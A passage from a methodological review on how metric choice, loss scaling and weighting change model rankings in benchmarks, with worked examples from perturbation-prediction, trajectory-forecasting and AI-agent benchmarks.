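Results were weaker for genes not perturbed in the training data, where GEARS struggled to beat the average even on the weighted metrics. After weighted training, it beat the average among the 5% of perturbations that affected the most genes. In this dataset, a better metric alone did not reverse the earlier finding.

A larger study by much of the same team, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, followed in October 2025. On metrics that separated good predictors from uninformative ones, deep networks beat the average, the untreated cells and the linear baselines, and in some cases also beat the additive baseline on pairs. When the study appeared in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2026, its title used the more cautious "can outperform" instead of "do outperform".

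The success of the additive baseline is evidence against the metrics explaining everything. The baseline makes a different prediction for each pair, so its success cannot be due to metrics that favour one average prediction for all. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had also repeated their comparison on the most strongly affected genes and found the same overall result, which is hard to explain by signal dilution. But they chose those genes by comparison with untreated cells, so the change shared by all perturbations could still have influenced the scores.

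In *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, slides for a November 2025 talk, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze respond to both criticisms. They accept that shared changes raise the average's score when untreated cells are the reference. But they find scores that use the perturbed average as the reference harder to interpret, and think it is unclear what a good baseline for them would be. They object to scoring only the most affected genes because this "lacks all negative examples", so a model is not penalized for wrongly predicting changes in other genes.

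WMSE only partly avoids this objection. A gene with a tenth of the highest t-score has a hundredth of the highest weight, so a false change of 1 in that gene adds no more to the WMSE than an error of 0.1 in the top gene.

Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze prefer squared error on highly active genes for training networks on this kind of data. They also suggest predicting outcomes other than gene activity, such as how fast cells multiply or whether immune cells become exhausted. These readouts are closer to what a laboratory would act on than any list of gene activities, but they require different data.

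The dispute remains open. The April 2026 review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, which Ahlmann-Eltze co-wrote, describes the value of deep networks for predicting the effects of perturbations as unsettled. In November 2026, *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* still stated that simple baselines often match complex models and that common metrics tend to favour the shared response.

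### Six models under two sets of weights

*The Metric Picks the Winner*, by Riya Bisht and Dhruv Agarwal, examines the question for drugs instead of genes. It began at a hackathon in May 2026, where the task was to predict how a human immune cell line responds to drugs absent from the training data, which covered 14,026 compounds. Scoring used 12,995 genes. Bisht and Agarwal used scaffold splits.

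The comparison covered six models. Two are ridge regressions, which are linear models that keep their coefficients small. One uses a fingerprint of the molecule, a list of which small substructures it contains, and the other uses general chemical descriptors. A retrieval model averages the measured responses of the most similar training compounds. A deep network uses only chemical information, while a fusion network also uses how closely the training compounds resemble the new one. The last model predicts the average response of all training compounds.

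The official weights were not available at first, so Bisht and Agarwal used a proxy that weighted each gene by the inverse of its variance. They later rescored the models with the official metric, whose weights follow Mejia and colleagues. The table shows the weighted squared errors, with ranks in brackets.

| Model | Proxy | Official metric |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network, chemistry only | 0.1113 (2) | 0.4977 (1) |
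| Fusion network | 0.1123 (3) | 0.5008 (2) |
| Retrieval | 0.1166 (6) | 0.5105 (3) |
| Ridge regression on descriptors | 0.1128 (4) | 0.5109 (4) |
| Ridge regression on fingerprints | 0.1100 (1) | 0.5126 (5) |
| Average response | 0.1155 (5) | 0.5390 (6) |

Switching from the proxy to the official metric drops ridge regression on fingerprints from first to fifth and raises the chemistry-only network from second to first. Someone who saw only the proxy would conclude that a linear model is enough, even though the official metric ranks a deep network first.

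Bisht and Agarwal exaggerate when they describe the ranking as flipping "almost end to end". The Spearman correlation between the two sets of ranks is 0.2, whereas a complete reversal would give −1. Nine of the 15 pairs of models keep their order. All six pairs that swap involve retrieval or ridge regression on fingerprints, so the other four models stay in the same order under both metrics. The top-ranked model does change, which is what matters to someone choosing a single model.

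The difference in weights may explain the change in rankings. Suppose a gene rises by 3 in response to one drug in ten and otherwise varies with a variance of 0.1. Its total variance across drugs is about 0.9, so the proxy gives it a ninth of the weight of an equally noisy gene that never responds. For the drugs that affect the gene, the official metric does nearly the opposite, giving more weight to more unusual responses. Ridge regression on fingerprints predicts values close to the average response, which the proxy penalizes only slightly and the official metric penalizes more.

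Weighting the error by gene changes the readout in the aggregate risk, because the weighted error equals the ordinary squared error computed after multiplying each gene's activity by the square root of its weight. By the general condition for linear readouts, the reversal means that neither model was at least as good as the other on every combination of genes for every drug.

Bisht and Agarwal used five folds of the data for the proxy but only two for the deep networks under the official metric, because each network took long to train. Part of the difference between the columns could therefore come from the choice of test compounds. They did compare the fusion network with ridge regression on the same 5,611 compounds under the official metric, and the network's error was 0.012 lower (95% interval 0.010 to 0.014). To fully isolate the metric's effect, they would also have to report the proxy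 ranking on those two folds.

That interval reflects variation between compounds but not between training runs. Variation between runs could matter because the gaps are small. The winning network leads ridge regression on fingerprints by about 3% under the official metric and trails it by about 1% under the proxy.

Bisht and Agarwal say that neither metric is wrong, since the two measure different things. This claim is hard to judge for the proxy because they did not score a technical duplicate. If the proxy ranked a duplicate below the average response, it would be a poor metric for almost any purpose. They did check that the true responses receive an error of zero, but that is true of every weighted squared error.

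The early use of the proxy also affected how they built the model. They tried giving the fusion network a summary of the retrieved responses, but left it out because it raised the proxy error by 1.9%. Retrieval rises from last place to third under the official metric, so, as they point out, the summary might have helped. A late change of metric can therefore call into question many earlier design choices as well as the final ranking.

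### Unfamiliar cells and several metrics

In *VCBench*, Mao and colleagues use data from seven studies to score nine models, six designed to predict perturbations and three reference baselines. They compare random splits with guided splits, which make the test cases less similar to the training data while keeping the number of cases the same.

The researchers used a trained network called STACK to turn the untreated cells of each of 170 cancer cell lines into a list of numbers. They then held out lines whose numbers were far from those of any training line. Averaged over nine models and three random seeds, overlap with the 50 most affected genes was 21% lower than with random splits, but the correlation between predicted and observed changes was only 3% lower, and the mean squared error was slightly better. A developer who looked only at correlation would conclude that unfamiliar cells hardly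 matter, even though the models were clearly worse at finding the affected genes.

Seven of the nine models had lower overlap in all three seeds, so the loss was not due to one or two bad models. All nine also became worse at predicting whether a gene's activity would rise or fall.

In a test on eight blood donors with guided splits, every model had a correlation above 0.9 between predicted and observed changes, but the overlap with the 50 most affected genes was only about 0.35. The data contain a single treatment, so a model can reach a high correlation by learning that treatment's typical effect, but it has to learn more than that to identify which genes respond most in a new donor.

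For single genes absent from training, the guided split lowered the overlap by 23% and the correlation by 7%, but it also lowered the squared error by about 10%. The error may be smaller on this harder test because its genes have weaker effects, which would reduce the error even for a model that predicts no change. Scoring such a model on both test sets would show whether this is the reason.

The top-ranked model also changed with the metric. For the cancer cell lines, PRNet ranked first at finding affected genes, while BioLORD ranked first on measures of overall gene activity. On new drugs, CPA and Latent Additive predicted the direction of change correctly for about 81% of the genes that responded, but their predicted responses were less than 30% of the true size. Linear Additive came closest to the true size but was right about the direction only 49% of the time.

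That last result shows why size alone is a poor readout. A prediction with the right overall size but no relation to the true response has, on average, twice the squared error of predicting no change. A laboratory that wants to know which genes a drug suppresses would be better off with CPA, even though its predicted changes are small. Someone who needs to choose a dose could not rely on any of the three.

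Mao and colleagues also varied the training loss of PRNet while keeping the data, the split and the network design fixed. Switching from a loss that compares individual gene activities to one that compares whole distributions of cells raised the accuracy for direction from 79.3% to 88.0%, but lowered the overlap with the 50 most affected genes from 14.4% to 4.4%.

The ranking of the two versions reverses between these metrics because the versions differ in what they can do. The direction score covers only genes known from the experiment to respond, whereas for the overlap the model has to find those genes itself. A laboratory that already has a list of genes and wants to know which way each will change should therefore prefer the version trained on distributions, while one looking for new drug targets should prefer the other version.

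Mao and colleagues summarised performance by averaging each model's rank over six metrics. No model came first in all four families of tasks. Linear Additive did best on new donors and Latent Additive did best on new drugs. Both are reference baselines. But the average rank depends on the choice of metrics. Two of the six measure overlap with the most affected genes, one for the top 50 and one for the top 200, so the average counts this overlap twice.

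### A reversal caused by copied predictions

Sometimes a ranking changes because the metric is faulty. In *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (October 2026), Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues tested eight methods on six datasets, with five splits of each. They varied the number of top genes in the score from 50 to 4,000 and recorded how often the top-ranked method differed from the one at 50. For precision, it differed in 86.7% of the 30 evaluations at the largest cutoff. For squared error, correlation and overlap, it differed in at most a third.

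With precision, methods also moved by an average of 2.58 places between the 50-gene cutoff and the largest cutoff. Shuffling eight methods at random would move them by 2.63 places on average and change the winner 87.5% of the time. The two rankings therefore differed about as much as two random orders would.

Part of the cause is how the scoring software handles predictions. Many methods predict one average profile per perturbation, but an experiment measures many cells, so the software copies the predicted profile once for each observed cell. It then uses a rank test to decide which genes differ between these copies and the untreated cells. The test treats each copy as an independent cell, which makes the evidence for a difference appear much stronger than it is.

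Suppose a gene's predicted activity is higher than its activity in 60 of 100 untreated cells. With a single prediction, the test gives a p-value of about 0.73, which is no evidence of a difference. With 100 copies of the same prediction, the test statistic is 7.62 times as large and the p-value falls to about 0.009.

In the experiments, 67.1% of all combinations of perturbation and gene counted as significant predicted changes. The figure was 69.2% even for a baseline that always predicts the average of the untreated cells. This can happen because a rank test compares how individual values rank, not their averages. If a gene is silent in 80 of 100 untreated cells and has an activity of 5 in the other 20, its average activity is 1. This average is higher than the activity in 80 of the cells, so copies of it look like an increase.

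Precision and overlap both compare the top of the predicted list of affected genes with the top of the observed list. They differ in how far down they go. For overlap, the comparison stops at the end of the observed list if that comes before the cutoff. For precision, it stops at the end of the predicted list. Suppose 300 genes truly respond, two models both rank those 300 first, and the cutoff is 4,000. If the first model's list has 400 genes and the second's has 6,000, their scores are:

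| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Genes in the predicted list | 400 | 6,000 |
| Overlap | 300/300 = 100% | 300/300 = 100% |
| Precision | 300/400 = 75% | 300/4,000 = 7.5% |

When copying has made tiny predicted changes significant, the precision score partly measures how the software prepared the predictions. A lower score would be fair if the second model really predicted changes in 6,000 genes. About a fifth of the perturbations had 1,000 or more genes that truly responded, while 95% of the predicted lists were at least that long. At a cutoff of 50, most of the true lists and most of the predicted lists are long enough, so the two scores largely agree.

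Copying probably does not explain every change in the ranking. Panagopoulos and colleagues describe it as a contributing cause and did not rerun the whole comparison with a corrected test. Mao and colleagues use the same scoring software, but their most relevant results concern overlap, which stayed fairly stable in this study.

We can distinguish this fault from a difference in goals by changing something that should be irrelevant and scoring the models again. The number of copies is not part of a model's prediction, so no laboratory's question depends on it. If changing it reorders the models, the metric needs repair. It also helps to score an uninformative baseline, such as one that predicts no change. That baseline should have almost no affected genes, but here more than two thirds of genes were counted as affected.

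To limit the problem, Panagopoulos and colleagues based their final comparison on the top 50, 100 and 200 genes. The table shows five of the eight methods. Two are random forests, which combine many decision trees. One forest uses a public catalogue of gene functions, and the other uses gene descriptions from a foundation model. The bilinear model comes from Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues.

| Method | Squared error | Correlation | Overlap |
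|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, gene functions | 0.127 | 0.55 | 7.2% |
| Random forest, foundation model | 0.118 | 0.52 | 7.1% |
| Average of training perturbations | 0.124 | 0.49 | 6.7% |
| Bilinear model | 0.143 | 0.48 | 6.1% |
| GEARS | 0.165 | 0.45 | 6.3% |

The random forest with gene functions has a higher correlation than the average of the training perturbations, but also a larger squared error. Copying a profile leaves its average unchanged, so this reversal does not depend on the copies. Only squared error reflects the overall size of the predicted changes, so the choice depends on whether the laboratory needs to know how large the changes will be.

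The average still beats GEARS and the bilinear model on all three measures, even though the scores cover only genes that responded, so leaving out the unresponsive genes is evidently not enough to make the average do badly. Panagopoulos and colleagues selected the responding genes by comparison with untreated cells, so the selection can include genes that respond to almost every perturbation, which the average predicts well. This supports Mejia and colleagues' decision to change the reference as well as the weights.

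Small cutoffs reduce the effect of copying but don't correct the test itself. For models that produce only a few independent predictions, Panagopoulos and colleagues recommend an exact version of the rank test without copies. That would remove the false precision, but it may find too few significant changes for a model that predicts only averages. An average seldom lies outside the range of individual cells, so even a perfect prediction would yield few significant changes. Ranking the genes by the size of their predicted change, and taking as many from the top as truly responded, would avoid the need for a significance test on the predictions.

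## Scaling the losses and choosing the weights

Once a developer has chosen a readout and a loss for every axis, each model has a risk on each axis, and the aggregate risk is their weighted sum. Doubling a loss changes the ranking in the same way as doubling its weight, so the scale of each loss matters as much as its weight.

### Units act as weights

Suppose the food-delivery company tests two models. In January it measures their average error in minutes. In the second city it measures the share of late orders for which the app gave no warning. The figures are invented.

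| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| January, average error in minutes | 5 | 6 |
| Second city, late orders without a warning | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Equal weights, January in minutes | 2.61 | 3.09 |
| Equal weights, January in hours | 0.152 | 0.135 |

Model A has the lower total if the company records the January errors in minutes, and model B does if it records them in hours. An error is 60 times as large a number in minutes as in hours, so giving the two tests equal weight with the January errors in minutes is equivalent to giving January 60/61 of the weight, or about 98%, with those errors in hours.

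In general, multiplying the loss on each axis by a constant c_k has the same effect on the ranking as replacing the weights α_k with:

α′_k = α_k c_k / Σ_j α_j c_j

The problem remains even if the losses have no units. Squared errors of 0.02 on one axis and 4 on another may come from equally bad predictions, but the second will dominate the sum.

### Three ways to scale a loss

The usual remedy is to replace each risk R_k with a normalised loss. Three methods are common:

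Division by a baseline: R_k / b_k

Placement between two controls: (R_k − g_k) / (b_k − g_k)

Min–max scaling: (R_k − min_k) / (max_k − min_k)

Here b_k is the risk of a simple baseline on axis k and g_k the risk of a very good predictor. The lowest and highest risks among the models being compared are min_k and max_k. The units cancel in all three. But the denominators differ between axes, and each one acts as a hidden weight. (The subtraction in the numerator lowers every model's loss by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the ranking.)

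For the delivery company, the baseline could be an app that always promises the average delivery time. Say it is off by 10 minutes in January and gives no warning for 40% of late orders in the second city, while an experienced dispatcher is off by 4 minutes and misses 2% of late orders. The company needs more than two models for min–max scaling, so it adds model C, with losses of 6.5 minutes and 0.27, and then model D, with losses of 10 minutes and 0.27.

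| Scaling, with equal weights | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Divided by the baseline | 0.525 | 0.513 |
| Between the dispatcher and the baseline | 0.346 | 0.364 |
| Min–max, with model C | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Min–max, with models C and D | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Model B wins in the first row and model A in the second. The dispatcher shows that only 6 of the baseline's 10 minutes are avoidable, so each minute gets more weight when the company uses both controls. That is arguably a better reason for a weight than the choice between minutes and hours, but using both controls is still a choice, and here it determines which model wins.

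The last two rows show the main weakness of min–max scaling. Model D is worse than A and B on both tests, yet including it puts B ahead of A, because D widens the January range and B's extra minute then counts for less. Rankings from min–max scaling therefore hold only for a fixed list of models.

Liu and Ren (2026) ran into a similar problem in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*. Their benchmark tests whether language models switch from reporting expert opinion to stating their own view when a user asks for it. They divide one of their measures by its 95th percentile across the eight models they tested. Adding a model can therefore change every model's score, and they can't compute any scores until the last model has finished. They call this a defect and recommend dividing by a fixed value. The defect did no harm in their data, since dividing by the maximum instead left the ranking unchanged.

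Dividing by a baseline's loss avoids this dependence, because the baseline stays the same whoever enters. It works badly if the baseline's loss on some axis is close to zero, since that axis will then dominate. Navarro and colleagues point to another difficulty. For road users, a natural baseline is to assume that everyone keeps moving at a constant speed. This is easy to understand, but it performs so poorly that comparing models with it does little to distinguish the good ones. A small trained network is harder to beat, but it is less clear what beating one means.

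A score is easier to interpret when two controls set the ends of its scale. The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge, which asked entrants to predict how unfamiliar human cell lines respond to turning down 300 genes, used this approach. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* describes the official score as an average of six metrics. On each metric, predicting the average response for every gene scores 0, and a replicate of the real experiment scores 1. The median entry scored 0.071, so most entries were much closer to the uninformative average prediction than to a replicate.

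But this scaling works only if the control that represents good predictions has a smaller error than the one that represents poor predictions. In the earlier example with 8,192 genes, a technical duplicate had an expected squared error of 0.04 and the average of all perturbed cells had 0.023. If a developer used these as the controls, the denominator would be negative and larger errors would get better scores. The challenge corrects its squared error for sampling noise, which in this example would reduce the duplicate's error to 0 and the average's to 0.003, making the denominator positive.

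Cutting off the scale can also hide differences. In the challenge, any squared error above a fixed threshold scores 0, and at first every entry from the month-long campaign exceeded it. The AI agents running the search therefore could not tell whether a change had improved the size of their predicted responses. A researcher noticed this, and the team's system then tracked the raw error as well. The campaign's largest gain, from 0.134 to 0.179, came three days later. The new entry also combined several new components, so tracking the raw error does not explain the whole gain, but the search was very unlikely to improve the size of the predictions without a way to measure it.

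Even after scaling, a loss's influence depends on how much the models differ on it as well as on its weight. Liu and Ren give 30% of the weight to the measure with the 95th percentile and 50% to the share of sentences in which a model states its own view. The models range from 0.795 to 1 on the first measure, so after weighting it can separate two models by at most 0.06 points. They range from 0.091 to 0.552 on the second, which can separate them by up to 0.23 points. The largest weighted difference on the second measure is therefore nearly four times that on the first, although the ratio of the weights is only 5 to 3.

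### Two scores for driving models

Navarro and colleagues use division by a baseline in ControlledShifts, their benchmarks for predicting the movement of road users. They turn the fraction upside down, so that higher is better:

ρ_m = error of the reference on measure m / error of the model on measure m

Score = (1/5) Σ_m √(ρ_m,seen · ρ_m,unseen)

The five measures are three kinds of position error, the share of scenarios in which every predicted path misses, and the share in which a predicted path comes too close to another road user. The square root combines the ratio on the familiar validation data with the ratio on the shifted test data.

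They calculate the score with two different references. For quality, the reference is a naive predictor that uses only the car's own past movement. For stability, it is the same model's performance when the data are split at random. These are the scores on BackgroundAgents, where they deleted irrelevant road users from crowded scenes:

| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 3.103 | 0.917 |
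| MTR | 2.512 | 0.991 |
| AutoBot | 2.463 | 0.824 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.852 | 0.915 |
| Naive predictor | 1.000 | 0.954 |

Wayformer leads on quality and MTR on stability. The naive predictor comes second on stability, although its error in final position on the test data is 12.8 metres and Wayformer's is 2.9. A model that already predicts badly can score well on stability because its predictions get little worse under shift. Navarro and colleagues report quality as well for this reason, and stability alone is not a good basis for choosing a model. When they average over all three benchmarks, eight of the ten pairs of models are ranked in opposite orders by the two scores.

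The five measures have equal weights, but the quality score mostly reflects position error. Wayformer's ratios for the three position errors are about 4.0, 4.5 and 4.9, which together make up 86% of its total. Its ratio for near-collisions is 0.66, which means its predicted paths come too close to other road users more often than the naive predictor's. This is a serious flaw in a model meant to help a car avoid collisions, but it barely affects the score.

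The result also depends on whether the model's error is the numerator or the denominator. Dividing each model's errors by the naive predictor's, and averaging in the same way, gives 0.49 for AutoBot, 0.56 for MTR and 0.57 for Wayformer, where lower is better. This moves AutoBot from third place to first and Wayformer from first to third. A model gains a lot from very small errors when its error is in the denominator, and loses a lot from large errors, such as Wayformer's near-collisions, when it is in the numerator. If a report says only that scores were "normalised by a baseline", readers can't tell which ratio it used.

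MTR's high stability also needs careful interpretation. Its position errors rose by over 20% on the test data, but its near-collisions fell by 39%, probably because of the deleted road users. If stability were calculated without near-collisions, MTR would still lead with 0.93, but the naive predictor would drop to 0.85, just behind Wayformer.

### When the weights are frequencies

Once the losses have a common scale, the developer needs a reason for each weight. The clearest one is how often each kind of case will occur in use. If a share π_k of those cases comes from P_k, the expected loss in use is:

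E[ℓ] = Σ_k π_k · E_{P_k}[ℓ] = Σ_k π_k R_k

This is the aggregate risk with α_k = π_k. It requires the same loss in the same unit on every axis, because a sum of minutes and missed warnings is not the expected value of any quantity. The weights must also match the frequencies exactly for the aggregate risk to equal the expected loss for every model. A model with a loss of 1 on axis k and 0 on the others has an aggregate risk of α_k and an expected loss of π_k, which are equal only if α_k = π_k.

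Normalisation can break this equality. After division by a baseline, the sum ranks models by expected loss only if α_k is proportional to π_k b_k. If January orders and second-city orders are equally common, and the baseline's errors on them are 10 and 5 minutes, the weights on the normalised losses should be 2/3 and 1/3. Equal weights would count each minute of error in the second city twice as heavily as each minute in January.

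The frequencies must also cover every case, including unshifted cases and those with two shifts at once. If 90% of orders will be ordinary, a sum over the shifted distributions gives the expected loss for only the other 10%. A model with a lower loss on that sum may still be the worse choice if it is slightly worse on ordinary orders.

Developers seldom know the frequencies, but they can survey people to estimate them. In *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 100 tasks that junior investment bankers do. They surveyed 193 people about which tasks are common and valuable, and used the answers to decide how many tasks of each type to include. Mergers and acquisitions account for 62 tasks and debt capital markets for 6. Every task counts equally in the average score, so each type's weight is its share of the tasks.

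In many benchmarks, the mix depends instead on what data the developers could find. *AcuityBench* (2026) tests whether language models can tell how urgent a medical case is. Weighting the four urgency levels equally, instead of weighting every case equally, moved some models by up to three places. Leaving out one of the five data sources moved GPT-5-mini from third place to eighth.

### Costs, priorities and equal shares

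Weighting by frequency alone treats every unit of loss as equally bad. If a minute of error costs more in some cases than in others, each weight should be proportional to frequency times cost, so that the weighted sum ranks models by expected cost. For example, 5% of orders may fall on days with severe weather, when each minute of error costs the company ten times as much as usual. Those orders should get 0.05 × 10 / (0.05 × 10 + 0.95), or about 34%, of the weight.

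Lau and colleagues use losses of this kind within each task. At least four bankers worked on every task. They wrote about 150 criteria per task on average and weighted each one 1 if it was nice to have, 3 if minor, 5 if major and 10 if critical. These weights are professional judgements, not measured losses, and a weighted sum captures only part of what the bankers judged. If the weights on a list of 150 criteria average 4, failing one critical criterion lowers the score by 1.7 percentage points, even though the bankers would not send such work to a client. GPT-5.4, the best of the nine models, scored about 58%, but only 2% of its results had no critical failure.

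When there are no costs to estimate, developers can state priorities, as Hu and Chen propose for virtual cells. *StoreBench* (2026), in which AI agents run an online shop, gives business results a weight of 0.7, reliability 0.2 and continuity 0.1. The meaning of such weights depends on how the losses are scaled. If both losses are fractions of a baseline's loss, giving one axis twice the weight of another means that the developer would accept a rise of up to 20 percentage points on the second axis for a fall of 10 on the first. Asking experts whether they would accept that trade is probably more reliable than asking which axis is more important, since people can answer the second question without thinking about the scale.

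Developers usually choose equal weights when they can't justify any others. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a proposed benchmark for controlling robots and similar systems, has 22 adjustable weights. It sets them to equal shares by default and acknowledges that no data support these values. Equal weights aren't neutral, because their effect depends on how the developer has divided up the list, as in the earlier example with three laboratories.

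*The Token Efficiency Index* (2026) uses equal weights only as a starting point. Its main method gives each organisation the weights most favourable to it, as long as no organisation would score above 1 with those weights. This avoids arguments about priorities, but because each organisation has its own weights, the scores no longer measure the same thing. The method is more useful for finding organisations that do badly even with their most favourable weights.

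### Correcting for redundant tests

Equal weights count a weakness twice when two tests measure nearly the same thing. *BenchScope* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.96 between scores on BBH and MMLU-Pro, two of the six benchmarks in a composite for language models.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, propose weights that near-duplicates share. Their method has four steps:

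1. Represent each test as a point, so that similar tests lie close together.
2. Draw a ball of radius r around every point.
3. Give each location inside the balls one vote, and split it equally among the tests whose balls contain that location.
4. Set each test's weight to its share of all the votes.

Suppose three tests lie at 0, 5 and 5.5 on a line, with r = 1. The first test shares none of its interval from −1 to 1, so it gets 2 votes. The other two share the stretch from 4.5 to 6 and each has another half unit of its own, so they get 1.25 votes each. The weights are 0.44, 0.28 and 0.28. As the third test moved toward the second, the weights would approach 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. If it moved to 7 or beyond, each test would get a weight of one third.

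Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that these weights have several desirable properties. Every test gets some weight, nearly identical tests get nearly equal weights, and a small change to a test changes the weights only slightly. Adding a near-copy of one test hardly affects the weights of distant tests. A natural stricter requirement is that a test and its near-copies together keep the weight the test had alone. Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that this requirement, combined with equal treatment of symmetrical tests, can force very different weights on two nearly identical tests.

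The developer has to choose the radius and how to measure the distance between tests, and both choices matter. Two hospitals may be close in the age of their patients but far apart in the scanners they use. A developer could measure distance by how similarly models score on the tests, as the correlation in *BenchScope* does, but the weights would then change with the models. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) instead derives the weights from written descriptions of the benchmarks, so for a fixed list of benchmarks they don't depend on the models.

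Correcting for redundancy makes sense as an improvement on equal weights when the number of tests of each kind is arbitrary, but it would be a mistake when the weights represent frequencies. For example, if three similar hospitals and one unusual one each treat a quarter of the patients, the similar ones should together keep three quarters of the weight.

### Three models on four axes

A small example shows how much the choice of weights can and cannot do. The invented losses are already on a common scale.

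| Axis | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modality | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Scale | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Context | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Perturbation | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Equal weights | 0.225 | 0.280 | 0.2625 |

Model A wins with equal weights, followed by C and then B. To see when C would overtake A, subtract A's losses from C's and weight the differences. Model A is ahead as long as:

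0.30 α_modality + 0.15 α_scale + 0.05 α_context − 0.35 α_perturbation > 0

Say perturbation has weight w and the other axes share the rest equally. Then A's aggregate risk is 0.15 + 0.30w and C's is 0.317 − 0.217w. They are equal at w = 0.32, so C wins if perturbation gets more than about a third of the weight. A laboratory that wants to predict the effects of new drugs could easily justify that. The same calculation for the other axes gives these results:

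| Axis whose weight changes | Weights at which C beats A |
|---|---|
| Modality | Below 0.14 |
| Scale | None |
| Context | None |
| Perturbation | Above 0.32 |

People who disagree about the scale and context axes can therefore choose between A and C without settling that disagreement, as long as the other axes share the rest of the weight equally.

A change of scale can have the same effect. If the developer doubled the perturbation losses, for instance by dividing them by a baseline with half the risk, equal weights would give 0.3375 for A and 0.2875 for C. This is equivalent to giving perturbation 40% of the weight on the original scale.

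No weights make B the best model, although it beats A on perturbation and C on modality and scale. Averaging A's and C's losses on each axis gives 0.25, 0.225, 0.225 and 0.275, all below B's 0.28. The average of their aggregate risks is therefore below 0.28 whatever the weights, so at least one of them always has a lower risk than B. Even the method of the Token Efficiency Index, applied to one minus each loss, gives B 0.975, while A and C both reach 1. A developer who prefers B because it has no weak axis needs a different rule, such as comparing each model's worst axis.

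### What published checks have found

Benchmark developers increasingly test how much their rankings depend on the weights, and most report stable rankings. Lau and colleagues separately replaced their weights of 1, 3, 5 and 10 with equal weights, a flatter scale and a much steeper one. They also tripled the weight of each of six categories of criteria in turn. GPT-5.4 stayed first throughout, and no model moved more than one place. The largest effect was a swap between the models in third and fourth place, which had originally scored 53.6% and 53.2%.

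*StoreBench* compares its weights with a set that emphasises reliability and another that counts only business results. Among the seven models, only fifth and sixth place changed. In *CogArena* (2026), where AI agents take part in psychological experiments, four sets of weights gave identical rankings, but second to fourth place depended on whether the average included every session or only those that produced measurable behaviour.

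Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FinTrace*, ranked 13 language models on financial tasks by a plain average of nine metrics. They noticed that this gave 67% of the weight to the six metrics judged by a language model, and the rest to the three calculated by a program. Splitting the weight evenly between the two groups swapped only one pair of neighbouring models in the middle of the ranking. Leaving out any single metric also changed at most one pair.

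The scaling of the judged metrics adds another hidden weight. Cao and colleagues divide the 1-to-5 scores by 5, so the worst possible answer gets 0.2 instead of 0. Rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 would increase the differences between models on these metrics by a quarter.

In Liu and Ren's comparison of eight models, the same four ranked highest and the same two ranked lowest under every rule that combined the measures. The order within the top three changed with the weights. DeepSeek-V3.2 is first in the published ranking, but Gemma-3-27B is first if only the share of sentences stating the model's own view counts. Liu and Ren therefore do not name a winner, which seems right, since the top three scores are also too close to separate statistically.

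The least stable result comes from *BenchScope*. It draws 10,000 random sets of weights for its six benchmarks, with every combination equally likely. The top model changes in 38% of the draws, and 23 models reach first place at least once. Many of these weights are unreasonable, such as those that put nearly everything on one benchmark, but the top model still changes in 19% of draws when the weights stay closer to equal. *BenchScope* also compares 4,576 models, so it has many more close rivals than the other studies. The choice of benchmarks affected the ranking more than the choice of weights.

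Rankings are stable in most of these studies largely because the leading models do well on most components. If one model is better on every component, no weights can reverse the order. One model is less likely to be better on all of them when the components are different kinds of shift, and results like those of models A and C are more realistic. The checks also mostly try a few alternatives chosen by the developers, and a reader may have quite different priorities.

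A break-even point is more informative because it gives the weight at which the winner changes. The break-even points below are calculated from the published scores, with the relative weights of the other components held fixed.

| Benchmark | Leader | Component | Current weight | Weight at which another model leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankerToolBench | GPT-5.4 | Client and marketing materials | 27% | 83% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
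| FinTrace | Claude Opus 4.6 | Correctness of the final answer | 11% | 48% (GPT-5.4) |
| Liu and Ren | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Sentences stating the model's own view | 50% | 71% (Gemma-3-27B) |
| ControlledShifts, BackgroundAgents | Wayformer | Near-collisions | 20% | 56% (AutoBot) |

GPT-5.4's lead is solid, because a bank would have to use the agents almost entirely for marketing materials before Claude Opus 4.6 became the better choice. FinTrace's ranking is more sensitive to the weights. Leaving out metrics one at a time never changed its top three, but someone who gives half the weight to whether the final answer is right should choose GPT-5.4 over the official winner. That is a reasonable priority for financial work, and the published checks don't show that it changes the winner.

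### What to publish

Developers who report an aggregate risk should also publish the losses of each model, the baseline and any other controls on every axis, in the original units. Readers can then undo the scaling and apply their own weights without running the models again. *StoreBench* reweights its totals this way, which works because they are simple sums of the component scores. It could not reweight the share of tasks passed, because the pass mark had been set for the original weights. Any result that depends on a threshold for the total has to be published separately for each set of weights or recalculated from individual cases.

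Evaluators should also state a reason for each weight, even if it is only that no better weights were available. If they write "Perturbation has a weight of 0.4 because 40% of our planned experiments use new drugs", readers can check the claim, and a laboratory with different plans can see that it should change the number. *EmbodiedGovBench* recommends trying at least three sets of weights and reporting every rank reversal. The sets should represent different plausible users, because small changes to the original weights will usually confirm the original ranking.

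Developers should also report the break-even points for the leading models and consider how plausible they are. With models A and C, a laboratory that thinks the weight of perturbation lies between 0.10 and 0.25 can choose A. One that thinks it lies between 0.25 and 0.40 cannot choose between the models from these figures. It would do better to find out how many of its future experiments will involve new perturbations than to refine the models' scores.

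## Alternatives to the weighted mean

In a weighted mean, a good result on one axis can make up for a bad result on another. That suits a laboratory that knows roughly how often each kind of case will occur. Other rules limit this compensation or avoid adding losses altogether, and using them can change which model ranks first on the same results.

### The worst case

The strictest rule scores each model by its largest loss on any axis. For models A, B and C from the earlier example with four axes, the largest losses are 0.45, 0.28 and 0.40. B therefore wins, although no fixed weights make it the best model. The reason lies in this identity:

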